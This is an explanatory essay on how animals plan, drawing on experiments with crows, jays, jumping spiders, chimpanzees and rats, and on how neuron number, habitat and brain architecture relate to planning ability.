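The crows learned to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to operate a food dispenser. They then learned the sequence of a trial, using only the tube. A crow looked at the baited apparatus for a minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later, it could choose a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple from a tray. After ten more minutes, it could return to the apparatus with its choice. In some training trials, the tube held apple and the tray held meat,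 so the crows did better to ignore the tools and eat the meat.

In the test, the crows saw either the platform or the dispenser. The right choice was now the stone or the hook, but in this kind of trial only the stick had earned them food before. A crow that relied on past reward alone should have taken the stick. Each of the four crows had ten trials, with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly in each. One chose correctly nine times, two chose correctly seven times, and the fourth chose correctly only three times.

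The crows may have learned in training to ignore the ball and the apple, leaving three real options. Even then, a guessing bird would get seven or more right only about 2% of the time. But five of the nine crows that started the experiment never reached the test, so three out of four is probably too high an estimate for the species.

This is the best evidence so far against a general preference for rewarded objects, but it doesn't show that the crows imagined using the tool. In training, each apparatus had gone with one tool, so a crow could succeed by remembering which apparatus it had seen and picking the matching tool. That requires a memory lasting five minutes, which is more than Lind's simulation used, but it doesn't require thinking about the future. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out some kind of associative learning. They suggest removing or destroying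 the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that understood the consequences should then take the apple.

*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019) provides similar evidence from a related experiment, in which crows had to use one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. The crows had to keep track of things they could not see, which is part of planning. Neither experiment tested a future need that differed from the present one, because the crows presumably wanted meat throughout.

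### Can animals remember the order of events?

Lind and his colleague Anna Jon-And have since argued more broadly that other animals can't remember sequences well enough to run through possible futures in their minds. In *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025), they propose that an animal keeps a separate memory of each recent sight or sound, and that these memories fade within seconds or minutes. After a green light and then a red one, the memory of the red light is stronger. The animal can use this difference to distinguish the sequence from its reverse, but it has no exact record of which light came first.

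Most of the evidence on animals' memory for sequences comes from discrimination tests, in which an animal must respond to one sequence and not to others. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 108 such experiments on 14 species of bird and mammal. The animals often confused red-green with green-red or green-green, sometimes after thousands of trials. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, bonobos did not master such a task in 2,400 trials, while five humans reached an average of 79% correct after about 22 trials.

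The model also explains some odd mistakes. Zebra finches learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB but not to AAB or BBA. They mostly didn't respond to ABBA, though they should have if they had learned that the first and last sounds must match. ABBA ends in BBA, so this is what one would expect if the last few sounds mattered most.

Lind and Jon-And argue that poor memory for order may reduce how much an animal has to learn. An animal that can tell ten stimuli apart has ten situations to learn about if it attends only to the latest one, but 100 if it attends to pairs and 1,000 if it attends to triples. The number of possible action sequences grows in the same way. With ten possible actions and one successful sequence, an animal acting at random would need about 1,000 attempts to find a sequence of three actions and ten billion to find a sequence of ten. Conditioned reinforcement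 avoids much of this search because the animal can learn the last step first and then the steps before it. Even so, young wild chimpanzees took almost four years to put together the five basic actions of cracking a nut with stones.

There is strong evidence that animals are slow to learn arbitrary sequences, but this is much weaker evidence that they don't plan. A planner has to keep imagined steps in order, but it can build them from separate facts learned through repeated experience, such as that a path leads to a stream and the stream leads to berries. It doesn't have to remember an arbitrary series of lights after seeing it once. Ivo Jacobs, Tomas Persson and Peter Gärdenfors make a related objection in *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025), arguing that predictive maps in the brain, cognitive control and brain activity during sleep provide overwhelming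 evidence that birds and mammals simulate events. Lind and Jon-And interpret much of the same evidence as associative learning.

Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that the usual tests are hard for animals because the sequences are meaningless. They dropped two items, one after the other, into an opaque tube above a box. If a ball of paper went in first and food second, the paper blocked the tube and kept the food within reach. With any other order or combination, the animal could not get the food from the tube and did better to choose a smaller reward. None of the 24 capuchins or 23 squirrel monkeys got past the training. None of the 13 chimpanzees passed the test within the planned 300 trials, although one passed after 324.

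Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, counting this as further evidence that animals struggle with sequences. They have the better case on the animals' results. Too few chimpanzees finished the version without a causal connection to tell whether the connection had helped. The task also required self-control and working memory, so failure is hard to interpret either way.

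The children's results are more of a problem for the hypothesis. Children found the version without a causal connection difficult until they were 10 or 11, but they can choose the right tool for a future problem years earlier. Difficulty with this kind of sequence test therefore doesn't show that someone can't plan. Reindl and colleagues point out that a participant may also fail because it hasn't realised that the order matters.

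The dispute has continued in 2026. In May, *Sequence as output, not limitation* argued that the hippocampus and similar structures let many species represent events as nested wholes, and that long strings of words are just the format human language uses. If so, tests with strings of lights are a poor measure of how animals represent events. The same year, *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* added another species that has trouble with such tests. The two papers are compatible, since an animal could represent familiar events well and still be bad at learning meaningless patterns.

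### Do the animals that pass have more neurons?

Neuron number does not neatly predict which species pass. The table uses the pallial neuron counts given earlier, plus Olkowicz and colleagues' figure for the Eurasian jay.

| Animal | Test | Result | Neurons in the pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Saving a token | Failed in 2008, passed in 2013 | 7.4 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | Preparing for a different future need | Failed | 1.7 billion |
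| Raven | Saving a tool or token | Passed | 1.2 billion |
| Eurasian jay | Preparing for a different future need | Passed | about 0.5 billion |
| Rat | Preparing for a different future need | Failed | 31 million |

The rat fits the idea that planning needs many neurons, but the macaque and the jay do not. Squirrel monkeys are another exception, because they have about half as many neurons in the whole brain as rhesus macaques but passed a test of future need that the macaques failed. Kabadayi and Osvath also report that monkeys don't solve tool- and token-saving tasks like those the ravens solved, and that the ravens did better with tokens than great apes, especially chimpanzees.

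It is too early to conclude that the wiring of a crow's brain, or a life spent storing food, matters more for planning than the number of neurons. A difference between two species' results could easily come from how they were trained or tested. The jays prepared by storing food, which they do anyway, while the monkeys and rats had to prepare in some other way. The ravens had 35 training trials with the token, and the amount of training has a large effect in Lind's model.

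The five main experiments, on apes, scrub-jays, ravens and New Caledonian crows, also tested only about 30 animals in total. None compared enough species for a phylogenetic regression, and pooling their results would mix tasks that may measure different abilities.

A rough calculation shows how many species would be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about this many independent species:

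number of species = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3

If neuron number accounted for half the variation in planning (r = 0.7), a study would need 14 species to detect the relationship. It would need 29 if neuron number accounted for a quarter (r = 0.5), and 85 if it accounted for 9% (r = 0.3). Because species are related to one another, the actual numbers would be higher.

Each species also needs enough animals for a reliable score. If three out of four crows pass, the true pass rate could be from 19% to 99%. If 15 out of 20 pass, the range is 51% to 91%. Testing 20 animals from each of 29 species would require 580 animals, about as many as MacLean and colleagues tested for self-control. But their cylinder test took ten short trials after a little practice. The four crows that reached the planning test first needed 20 to 25 trials just to learn the order of events, and a full trial lasted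 more than 15 minutes.

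## Route planning and the demands of the habitat

In experiments, Eurasian jays have prepared for a future need that differed from their current one, while rhesus macaques, with more than three times as many pallial neurons, have not. Perhaps jays plan well because planning benefits animals that store food. If so, planning ability should correlate more closely with the demands of an animal's way of life than with the size of its brain. Route planning is a good way to test this, because most animals have to find their way to food or away from danger, and researchers can observe the routes they take.

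### Detours by jumping spiders

*Portia* is a genus of tropical jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders. Their prey can kill them, so they often take a roundabout route to a safer point of attack. Jumping spiders see well enough to identify a motionless animal up to 30 body lengths away.

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, placed each *Portia* on a platform 25 centimetres high. From the platform, the spider could see two dishes, each hanging from the end of a bent metal rod, and its prey, a dead spider dangling above one of them. To reach the prey, the *Portia* had to climb down, cross the base and climb the correct rod. It lost sight of the prey when it left the platform and could not see the prey again until well along the route. In some layouts it had to walk directly away from the prey, or pass the start of the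 wrong rod. The spiders had grown up in the laboratory and took the test only once, so they could not have learned the route by trial and error.

Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 spiders in six pairs of layouts. Many spiders never touched either rod, but those that did usually chose the correct one. The preference was statistically significant in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, very few spiders chose a rod when the prey was in one particular dish. Almost half of the spiders that chose the wrong rod gave up at the top of its first upright section. They could not see the prey from there, and the researchers did not know how the spiders recognised the mistake.

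Later results were even clearer. In *The execution of planned detours by spider‐eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider on a tower surrounded by water, which the spiders avoid. Two walkways led to two boxes, only one of which held prey. The researchers removed the prey once the spider left the tower, so the spider could not find the way by sight or smell. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) gives the totals as 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones, a success rate of 94%.

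One simple explanation is that a spider without a straight path to its prey heads for any object that will bring it closer, as David Hill proposed for other jumping spiders in 1979. This cannot explain why *Portia* walks away from the prey to reach the correct rod. A better explanation is that the spider follows the rod with its eyes from the prey back to the ground, then remembers where the rod starts. It would still be choosing a route in advance, but it would not have to imagine walking along it. Tarsitano wrote that *Portia* scans the possible route to plan the first stage of its detour, according to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*.

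The spiders seem to remember something about the prey they are heading for, as well as where to start. In another experiment that Cross and colleagues describe, the number of prey sometimes changed while the spider was on its way. Spiders that had seen one prey animal and then found two, or the reverse, were less likely to finish the detour than those that found the same number as before.

Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain. Cross and colleagues note that estimates for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands, far below the honeybee's count of more than 800,000. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* reports that octopuses, which have much larger brains, chose correctly in only about three of four trials in a somewhat similar test. The tests differed too much for a fair comparison of the two animals, but choosing between two visible routes clearly doesn't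 require a large brain.

Habitat seems to affect problem-solving even within one species of *Portia*. Cross and colleagues compare two populations from the Philippines, one from a lowland rainforest with many kinds of prey spider and the other from a highland pine forest with fewer. *Portia* lures spiders by plucking their webs, and the rainforest *Portia* were more inclined to try different signals until one worked. They were also more inclined to use trial and error to escape from an island in a tray of water, a problem they are not known to face in nature. This supports the ecological explanation, because two populations of one species are unlikely to differ much in neuron number, though the evidence is about trial and error rather than planning.

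### Where looking ahead helps prey escape

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) used computer simulations to find out which habitats make planning useful. Animals can see about 100 times farther in air than in water, so a fish may have only about a second to react to a predator, while an animal on land can have much longer to decide what to do.

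In the simulations, a prey animal had to cross a grid to reach safety while a predator chased it. The prey knew the whole map and how the predator chose its moves. A planning prey imagined possible moves and the predator's responses, chose the most promising move, and planned again after each turn. It could imagine up to 5,000 situations before moving. That sounds like a lot, but with four directions to choose from, it covers only about six moves:

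4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves

The shortest route to safety took 14 moves, and there are about 268 million possible sequences of that length. Even the best planner therefore had to choose its early moves without seeing how the journey would end.

Mugan and MacIver compared the planning prey with one that relied on habit. The habit-based prey chose among paths that had previously led a planning prey to safety, favouring those that had worked best, and followed its chosen path to the end wherever the predator went.

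In open water, imagining more situations improved survival mainly when the prey could see a long way. But habit worked about as well as the deepest planning at all five visual ranges tested. The prey did best by keeping to the edges, so the successful routes were nearly all alike and it had little need to work out a new one each time.

In the land environments, the researchers varied the number of obstacles across 200 layouts. Prey that planned did better than prey that relied on habit at intermediate levels of clutter (p < 0.0001), but there was no reliable difference in very open or very cluttered layouts. At intermediate levels, the planning prey could hide behind obstacles or draw the predator to one side before escaping. When the researchers shortened the planning prey's visual range in these layouts, it did no better than habit-based prey that could see farther.

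Mugan and MacIver then matched the layouts to real habitats by comparing the gaps between obstacles with gaps in natural vegetation. Planning had a reliable advantage over habit in layouts that resembled land, but not in those that resembled sparse coastal seabeds or dense habitats such as coral reefs. Planning helped most in landscapes with patches of open and closed ground, like a savanna.

An animal can benefit from planning even if it plans only some of the time. Prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones survived about as often as prey that planned every move. Rats behave similarly when they pause at a junction in a maze.

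The simulations probably exaggerate the value of planning, because they compare it with an unusually rigid kind of habit in which the prey follows a complete path. Mugan and MacIver reasonably chose complete paths so that the planning and habitual prey would start with the same knowledge. But a real animal can learn different habitual responses to a predator on its left and one on its right, without imagining what the predator will do next, and planning would have a smaller advantage over these more flexible habits. The prey's perfect map and accurate knowledge of the predator also made planning easier than it would be in nature.

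A suitable habitat may not be enough for an animal to plan. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in birds and mammals. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also depend on absolute brain size and on the faster neural processing of warm-blooded animals, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps planned.

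### Getting to the figs first

Wild chimpanzees have to decide when to travel as well as where to go. Figs are available only briefly and many other animals eat them, so a chimpanzee that arrives late may find an empty tree. *What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) describes a study of this problem that Janmaat and her colleagues published in 2014. They followed five females in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, for a total of 275 days when fruit was scarce, and recorded where each one slept and ate breakfast.

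The female chimpanzees left their nests earlier for figs, but only when the tree was far away. They arrived at distant and nearby fig trees at about the same time, as one would expect if they had allowed for the journey. They sometimes left up to two hours later for other food, such as *Panda* nuts, which only chimpanzees can open, so there was little reason to hurry. Waiting for daylight also made it safer to cross a forest floor where leopards hunt.

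Janmaat argues against the explanation that the chimpanzees found figs only because they happened to leave early, and that those that left late missed the figs and ate something else. Her reason is that the late risers did not check any fig trees before eating other food. The females also travelled faster towards figs than towards other breakfasts, and those that left in the dark were nervous, so they probably had a reason for going.

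A chimpanzee could still have learned that it helps to start early for certain distant trees, without imagining the journey. Janmaat replies that the more things an animal must take into account, such as distance, type of fruit and competition, the more often it will face a new combination. That makes simple habit a less likely explanation, but the researchers could not control what the chimpanzees had learned before the study.

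The chimpanzees' sleeping places are further evidence of planning. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *The early chimp gets the fig* reports that the chimpanzees tended to build their nests on the way to the next day's breakfast when other animals were likely to compete for the fruit. A female chooses her nest the evening before, so she may be preparing for the next day's meal, but she might also sleep near a tree because she had been feeding in that area.

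Wild orangutans may also plan about a day ahead. Males give long calls that indicate which way they will travel over that time. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* links this to scarce, scattered fruit and the large amount of energy needed to move a heavy body through trees. These apes have large brains as well as difficult diets, so we can't tell from their behaviour which matters more for planning.

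### Brain activity that runs ahead of a rat

Behaviour alone rarely reveals whether an animal goes through a route in its mind before setting off. Recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation, provide more direct evidence. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place.

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded up to 250 hippocampal neurons at once in each of four rats. The rats searched a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells for liquid chocolate. The chocolate appeared alternately in an unpredictable well and in a "home" well, which changed only between days. For the first 19 trials each day, the rat started each trip home from a different well, so it could not repeat an earlier trip.

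When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in rapid sequences, as if it were moving across the arena. Each sequence lasted about a tenth of a second and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. Sequences that began away from home were more likely to end at the home well than anywhere else. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences tended to follow the path there instead. The direction the rat was facing did not explain the match.

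This looks like a preview of the route, but it doesn't prove that the rat used the preview to choose. The arena had no barriers, so the rat did not have to compare a blocked route with a clear one. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals without a working hippocampus can still take new routes to a goal that stays in one place. The preview may matter more when the goal keeps changing, as it did in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment.

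Rats failed a test of preparing for a future need that differed from their current one, but they seem able to preview a route to something they already want. These abilities are probably separate, and one may require different wiring or more neurons than the other.

### Hunger as a reason to plan

Many researchers think the need to find food drove much of the evolution of intelligence. Under Alexandra Rosati's 2017 foraging cognition hypothesis, species whose food is harder to find or obtain should have better memory, self-control and decision-making. *Travel linearity and speed of human foragers and chimpanzees* describes the closely related ecological intelligence hypothesis, in which spatial abilities evolved to help animals find scattered, short-lived food. Animals with large home ranges should benefit most from these abilities, because they have more places to remember and further to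 travel if they make a mistake.

*Where and what?* tested part of this idea in three primate species and found that those that ate more fruit searched more efficiently. After feeding where fruit was clustered, only the Tonkean macaque, the species most dependent on fruit, found scattered fruit more often than expected by chance. But the study tested few animals, and the macaques may have done better because they were more motivated or faced more competition.

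A harder habitat doesn't necessarily favour every kind of memory. In *Ecology dictates the value of memory for foraging bees*, bumblebees with good short-term memory had an advantage when food was plentiful. Among chickadees where winters are harsh, birds with better long-term memory were more likely to survive. The hypothesis therefore has to specify which ability a habitat should favour, because otherwise it could explain almost any result.

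Warm-blooded animals need much more food than cold-blooded ones. In their endothermic brain hypothesis, Mathias Osvath and colleagues propose that this need favoured animals that could explore efficiently by running richer simulations of their surroundings. They propose that it also led, over time, to larger brains, more densely packed neurons and changes in wiring.

Caspar and colleagues consider the theory sound in principle but find little support for it in fossils. They review nine extinct groups with evidence of warm-bloodedness, including ichthyosaurs and plesiosaurs. Only pterosaurs had a widespread increase in brain size, although a few dicynodont species also had larger brains. *Majungasaurus*, a dinosaur from the end of the Cretaceous, probably still had a brain organised much like a crocodile's. The review leaves out the branches closest to birds and mammals, where brains did grow,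 but warm-bloodedness seems to have evolved there well before much of that growth.

Fossils preserve the shape of the space around the brain, but not the number of neurons or how the animal explored. In most of these groups the brain did not fill that space, so even brain size is uncertain. The fossils are still evidence against the claim that warm-bloodedness reliably leads to larger brains, but they are weaker evidence about whether warm-bloodedness makes planning more useful. It might help planning evolve without making it inevitable.

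### Are habitat and brain size really rivals?

Ecology can explain why planning evolved, even if the ability to plan depends on the scale of the brain. Where fruit is scattered, natural selection may favour animals that plan, and if planning takes more neurons, their descendants will have larger brains. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a meta-analysis consistent with this account, which found that brain size was associated with diet, home range and the time of day when a species is active, but not with group size.

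The influence could also run the other way, because a larger brain may let an animal use a larger range or a more difficult diet. The Max Planck Institute presents the chimpanzees' early trips as a way to get the extra energy that large brains need, so planning may help supply the energy for the brain it depends on.

The two explanations make different predictions about species with equal numbers of neurons. If habitat affects planning only by increasing the number of neurons, a fruit-eater and a leaf-eater with the same number should plan equally well. If habitat also shapes wiring or inherited skills, the fruit-eater should plan better. Diet breadth predicted primates' self-control even after researchers controlled for brain volume, but no comparable study of planning exists.

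*Portia* is the best evidence that a demanding way of life can produce some route planning without a large brain. But a spider on a tower has only two fixed routes to examine, while prey dodging a predator may face thousands of possible sequences of moves, which change at every step. Habitat may determine whether an animal plans at all, and neuron number may limit how many possibilities it can consider. Researchers could test this by giving spiders and larger-brained hunters a choice of two, four or eight walkways. If neuron number sets the limit, the spiders' accuracy should fall sooner as the number of walkways increases.

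## Brain architecture and the source of goals

Elephants and whales have the largest brains on Earth, but there is no good evidence that they are the best planners. They are the usual counterexample to the idea that larger brains make animals more intelligent, and they also seem to count against the idea that neuron number limits how far ahead an animal can plan. Recent counts of their neurons have weakened this objection.

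### Elephants and whales

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The cerebellum held 250.7 billion of them, the cortex 5.6 billion, and all the other regions together about 0.7 billion. The elephant's cortex weighed 2.8 kilograms, more than twice as much as a human's, but each milligram of its grey matter, the tissue that contains neurons' cell bodies, held 3,661 neurons, compared with 21,450 in humans.

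Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk or from very low-pitched calls, though nobody had traced the connections to check.

*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice as many as humans have by the same method. The paper concluded that the number of cortical neurons could not explain why humans are more intelligent. In 2019, Sam Ridgway and colleagues published an even higher figure of 43 billion for the killer whale.

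The 2025 study *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* suggests that such figures are far too high. An earlier estimate gave the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons. The new study used a different method on the right half of one male's brain, with the cortex cut into 148 blocks, and estimated 3.2 billion for the whole cortex. If other whales follow the pattern of their hoofed relatives, a short-finned pilot whale has about 3 billion and a killer whale about 4.7 billion, which is less than a third of the human figure.

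The researchers blame the older figures on sampling. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per whale and scaled up, so each neuron they counted stood for almost 190 million. But a small sample mainly adds random error, and the error from counting 198 neurons is modest:

relative error ≈ 1 / √198 ≈ 7%

Their counts for ten whales all fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons, so chance can't explain the result if the true number is near 3 billion. One of the methods must be biased. The older counts may have missed regions where neurons are sparse, since the first minke study used only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices. Or the stain in the new study may have failed to mark many whale neurons. The two minke studies roughly agree on the number of other cells, which the 2025 researchers take as a sign of accuracy. But this agreement wouldn't reveal a faulty stain, because 9.6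 billion neurons miscounted as other cells would make up only 7% of the 133 billion cells in that category.

A better argument for the lower number is that it closely fits the counts for giraffes and other hoofed mammals. The pilot whale figure implies more than ten times the density expected from those relatives. The lower number is probably closer to the truth, although it comes from a single whale.

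Elephants and whales are therefore still good evidence against judging intelligence by brain weight, and elephants are also good evidence against judging it by the total number of neurons. Neither is now a clear counterexample to the idea that intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons. They don't strongly support that idea either, because few experiments allow a fair comparison between whales and apes. Each whale neuron may also process less information. Cortical neurons in minke whales have shorter branches and fewer points of contact than those in giraffes, and all of them contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with about 35% of cortical neurons in hoofed mammals.

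### Distance and speed

A neuron count alone is not enough to compare intelligence if a neuron can do more in one brain than in another. Dicke and Roth (2015) argue that intelligence in mammals corresponds best to a combination of the number of cortical neurons, their packing density, the distance between them, and the speed at which signals travel along their fibres. Together these determine what they call information-processing capacity. *Evolution of the human brain* gives the reasoning behind this kind of measure. An animal that can take in more information about its surroundings, compare it with more memories and do so faster will respond better to a challenge.

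Density matters partly because it affects distance. If neurons are spread evenly, the space between them changes with the cube root of their density. For the elephant and the human, this gives:

elephant spacing / human spacing = (21,450 / 3,661)^(1/3) ≈ 1.8

A signal in the elephant's cortex must therefore travel almost twice as far to reach a neighbouring neuron. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) reports a much higher density in carrion crows, about 156,000 neurons per milligram of pallium, which would put their neurons only half as far apart as human neurons.

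The measure explains why crows are cleverer than their brain weight suggests and why elephants don't outthink humans. But it has four components, and it can fit many different rankings if we change how much each one counts. The research on innovation in wild birds is also evidence against counting density heavily in its own right, since birds with more neurons per milligram innovated less.

Neuron density doesn't fully explain the raven's success either, because the chimpanzee still has six times as many pallial neurons. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose point out in *Why birds are smart* that dense packing and a large pallium narrow the gap between birds and apes but don't close it.

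### What clever birds and apes have in common

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 324 million years ago. If both groups later evolved the same feature independently, and it appears in their cleverest members, it may be hard to be clever without it. In their 2024 article, Güntürkün and colleagues propose four such features:

- many associative neurons, which lie between the areas that handle the senses and those that control movement
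- a region that works like the prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply to the associative areas of fibres that release dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from reward
- a working memory that relies on changing patterns of activity, including short bursts, rather than on steady firing

Neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, the bird counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, are active while a bird holds something in memory. Some respond to abstract rules or to numbers, including zero. Unlike the prefrontal cortex, this region has no layers, so these abilities do not require them.

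The best evidence on associative neurons comes from Ströckens and colleagues, who counted neurons in four birds from each of six species. The ostrich was the critical comparison because it has the largest brain of any living bird but is not known for being clever. The table gives averages for one half of the brain and combines the two main associative areas, the mesopallium and the nidopallium.

| Bird | Neurons in the pallium | Neurons in associative areas | Associative share |
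|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 409 million | 330 million | 81% |
| Carrion crow | 336 million | 272 million | 81% |
| Hooded crow | 302 million | 238 million | 79% |
| Ostrich | 208 million | 124 million | 60% |
| Chicken | 62 million | 46 million | 74% |
| Pigeon | 40 million | 31 million | 78% |

The three members of the crow family had about two to three times as many associative neurons as the ostrich, although the ostrich's pallium weighed more than three times as much. But they had roughly as many neurons as the ostrich in the hyperpallium, which handles sensation and movement. This fits the idea that the location of neurons matters as well as their number.

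A pigeon's associative share is almost the same as a crow's, so the crow differs from the pigeon in scale, with about eight times as many neurons of every kind. Pigeons also have a nidopallium caudolaterale with plenty of dopamine fibres, and even crocodiles have a tiny one. These features may be necessary for complex thought, but they can't explain why crows learn new rules more easily than pigeons. Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative and recommend comparing the detailed wiring of related species that differ in ability, which would be a much better test of architecture.

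### Loops and small circuits

Architecture matters more clearly in comparisons between distantly related animals. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue that the major advances were changes in how information flows through the nervous system, and they distinguish five arrangements. A hydra, a small relative of jellyfish, has a net of nerves with no centre. Flatworms and nematode worms have a central brain, through which signals pass mainly in one direction, from the senses to the muscles. Insect brains have many loops, so later stages of processing can influence earlier ones. Vertebrates and octopuses have several systems of loops that work in parallel and affect each other. Humans can also represent how they are tackling a task and use that representation to change their approach.

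Loops are important for planning. A signal that keeps circulating can preserve information after the event that caused it, so the animal can link events separated in time. Loops can also help an animal predict the effects of its own movements. They may first have evolved because they save energy. A network with loops can reuse the same neurons instead of sending the signal through more layers. This takes longer but needs fewer cells, so better wiring can partly substitute for a larger brain.

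The main evidence comes from maps of the neural connections in nematodes and fruit flies. The maps show a difference in information flow, but a fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and the best-studied nematode has 302, so the animals differ in more than wiring. Nematodes also have some loops, so the boundary is a matter of degree. Barron and colleagues accept that their explanations of how each transition happened are speculative. Their scheme also puts ravens, pigeons, rats and chimpanzees in the same category, so it can't explain why some of these animals seem to plan better than others.

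In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued more directly against the importance of size. They argued that large brains are large partly because big bodies need bigger neurons, and partly because the brains contain many copies of similar circuits. Extra copies make perception more precise and increase memory, but Chittka and Niven doubted that they often produce new kinds of behaviour. Computer models suggested that a few hundred neurons would be enough for simple counting. In 2019, Vera Vasas and Chittka built an artificial network of four neurons that could do it by inspecting the items one after another, as a bee might.

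A real bee can learn to find its way over kilometres around its hive in less than 20 minutes of flying, according to The Conversation (2023). A model of one skill, however, provides little evidence about how many neurons an animal needs. The modeller chooses the task, and the four-neuron network can only estimate number, whereas an animal has to recognise which of many tasks it faces, learn new ones and avoid confusing them.

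Precision and memory may also matter more than Chittka and Niven allowed. Errors accumulate over the steps of a plan, so a small gain in precision can make a long plan much more reliable. More copies of an existing circuit could therefore make planning worthwhile for an animal that previously did better by relying on habit.

### From lizards to humans

How much agency an animal has depends on how the parts of its brain control one another. The psychologist Michael Tomasello bases *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) on this idea. He starts with feedback control, as in a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. He describes four forms of agency, using living animals as models of extinct ancestors.

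A lizard chasing an insect is a goal-directed agent. It compares what it perceives with its goal, corrects its course and can stop if a predator appears. A squirrel is an intentional agent, with an extra level of control that lets it imagine more than one option before jumping and compare where each would lead. Great apes are rational agents, with another level that monitors the decision. An ape can notice that it doesn't know enough and look for more information, or reconsider its choice. Humans add control that several people share. Two hunters can form a joint goal and hold each other to it, and a community can regulate its members through norms.

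This sequence helps in interpreting particular experiments. Chasing prey requires only a lizard's level of control, whereas the planning in the crow and ape experiments would require at least a squirrel's. The evidence for Tomasello's order is less convincing. In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter found that apes that hadn't seen where food went often looked into tubes before choosing one, as expected if they could monitor their own knowledge. But Robert Hampton and colleagues reported in 2004 that rhesus macaques did much the same, so this level of control may not have begun with apes.

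Other animals also fit the sequence badly. *Portia* spiders choose a route before setting off, although they have far smaller brains than lizards. Caspar and colleagues note that reptiles perform as well as some birds and mammals in several areas of cognition. Barron and colleagues object more generally that accounts built around abilities can easily give too much importance to whatever makes humans look special. They include Tomasello's earlier work on shared intentions among these accounts.

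Tomasello's levels better explain how an animal pursues a goal than why it has that goal. A squirrel that can compare three branches is better than a lizard at reaching food, but this ability doesn't explain why the squirrel is hungry.

### Where an animal's goals come from

In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum, and takes up about 96% of the human brain. It starts with no useful knowledge and acquires knowledge and skills during the animal's life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger and body temperature, and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. Its largely inborn circuits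 produce drives such as hunger, thirst and fear, along with signals that mark events as good or bad.

On this account, a young rat likes sugar without having to learn to. When it tastes some, inborn circuits produce a reward signal, and the learning subsystem learns which sights and actions came before the signal. Later, the rat can think of going back to where it found the sugar. The learning subsystem predicts what will follow, the steering subsystem responds to that prediction based on the body's current needs, and the rat goes if the response is favourable enough.

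Several lines of evidence support such a division. Bjorn Merker's 2007 review, *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, describes rats that lost their cortex soon after birth. As adults, they still groomed, ate, played and defended themselves. They could also mate and raise young, though less skilfully than other rats. The basic drives evidently don't need a cortex. In 2011, Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate one type of neuron in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice. The mice began eating eagerly within minutes, without any training.

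There is also good evidence that the cortex is flexible in what it learns. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual cortex do.

An experiment that Byrnes has discussed shows how the two subsystems might work together. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of unpleasantly salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt, a craving they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats eagerly approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in their new state. They had learned what the lever predicted, but an inborn drive changed how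 they felt about it.

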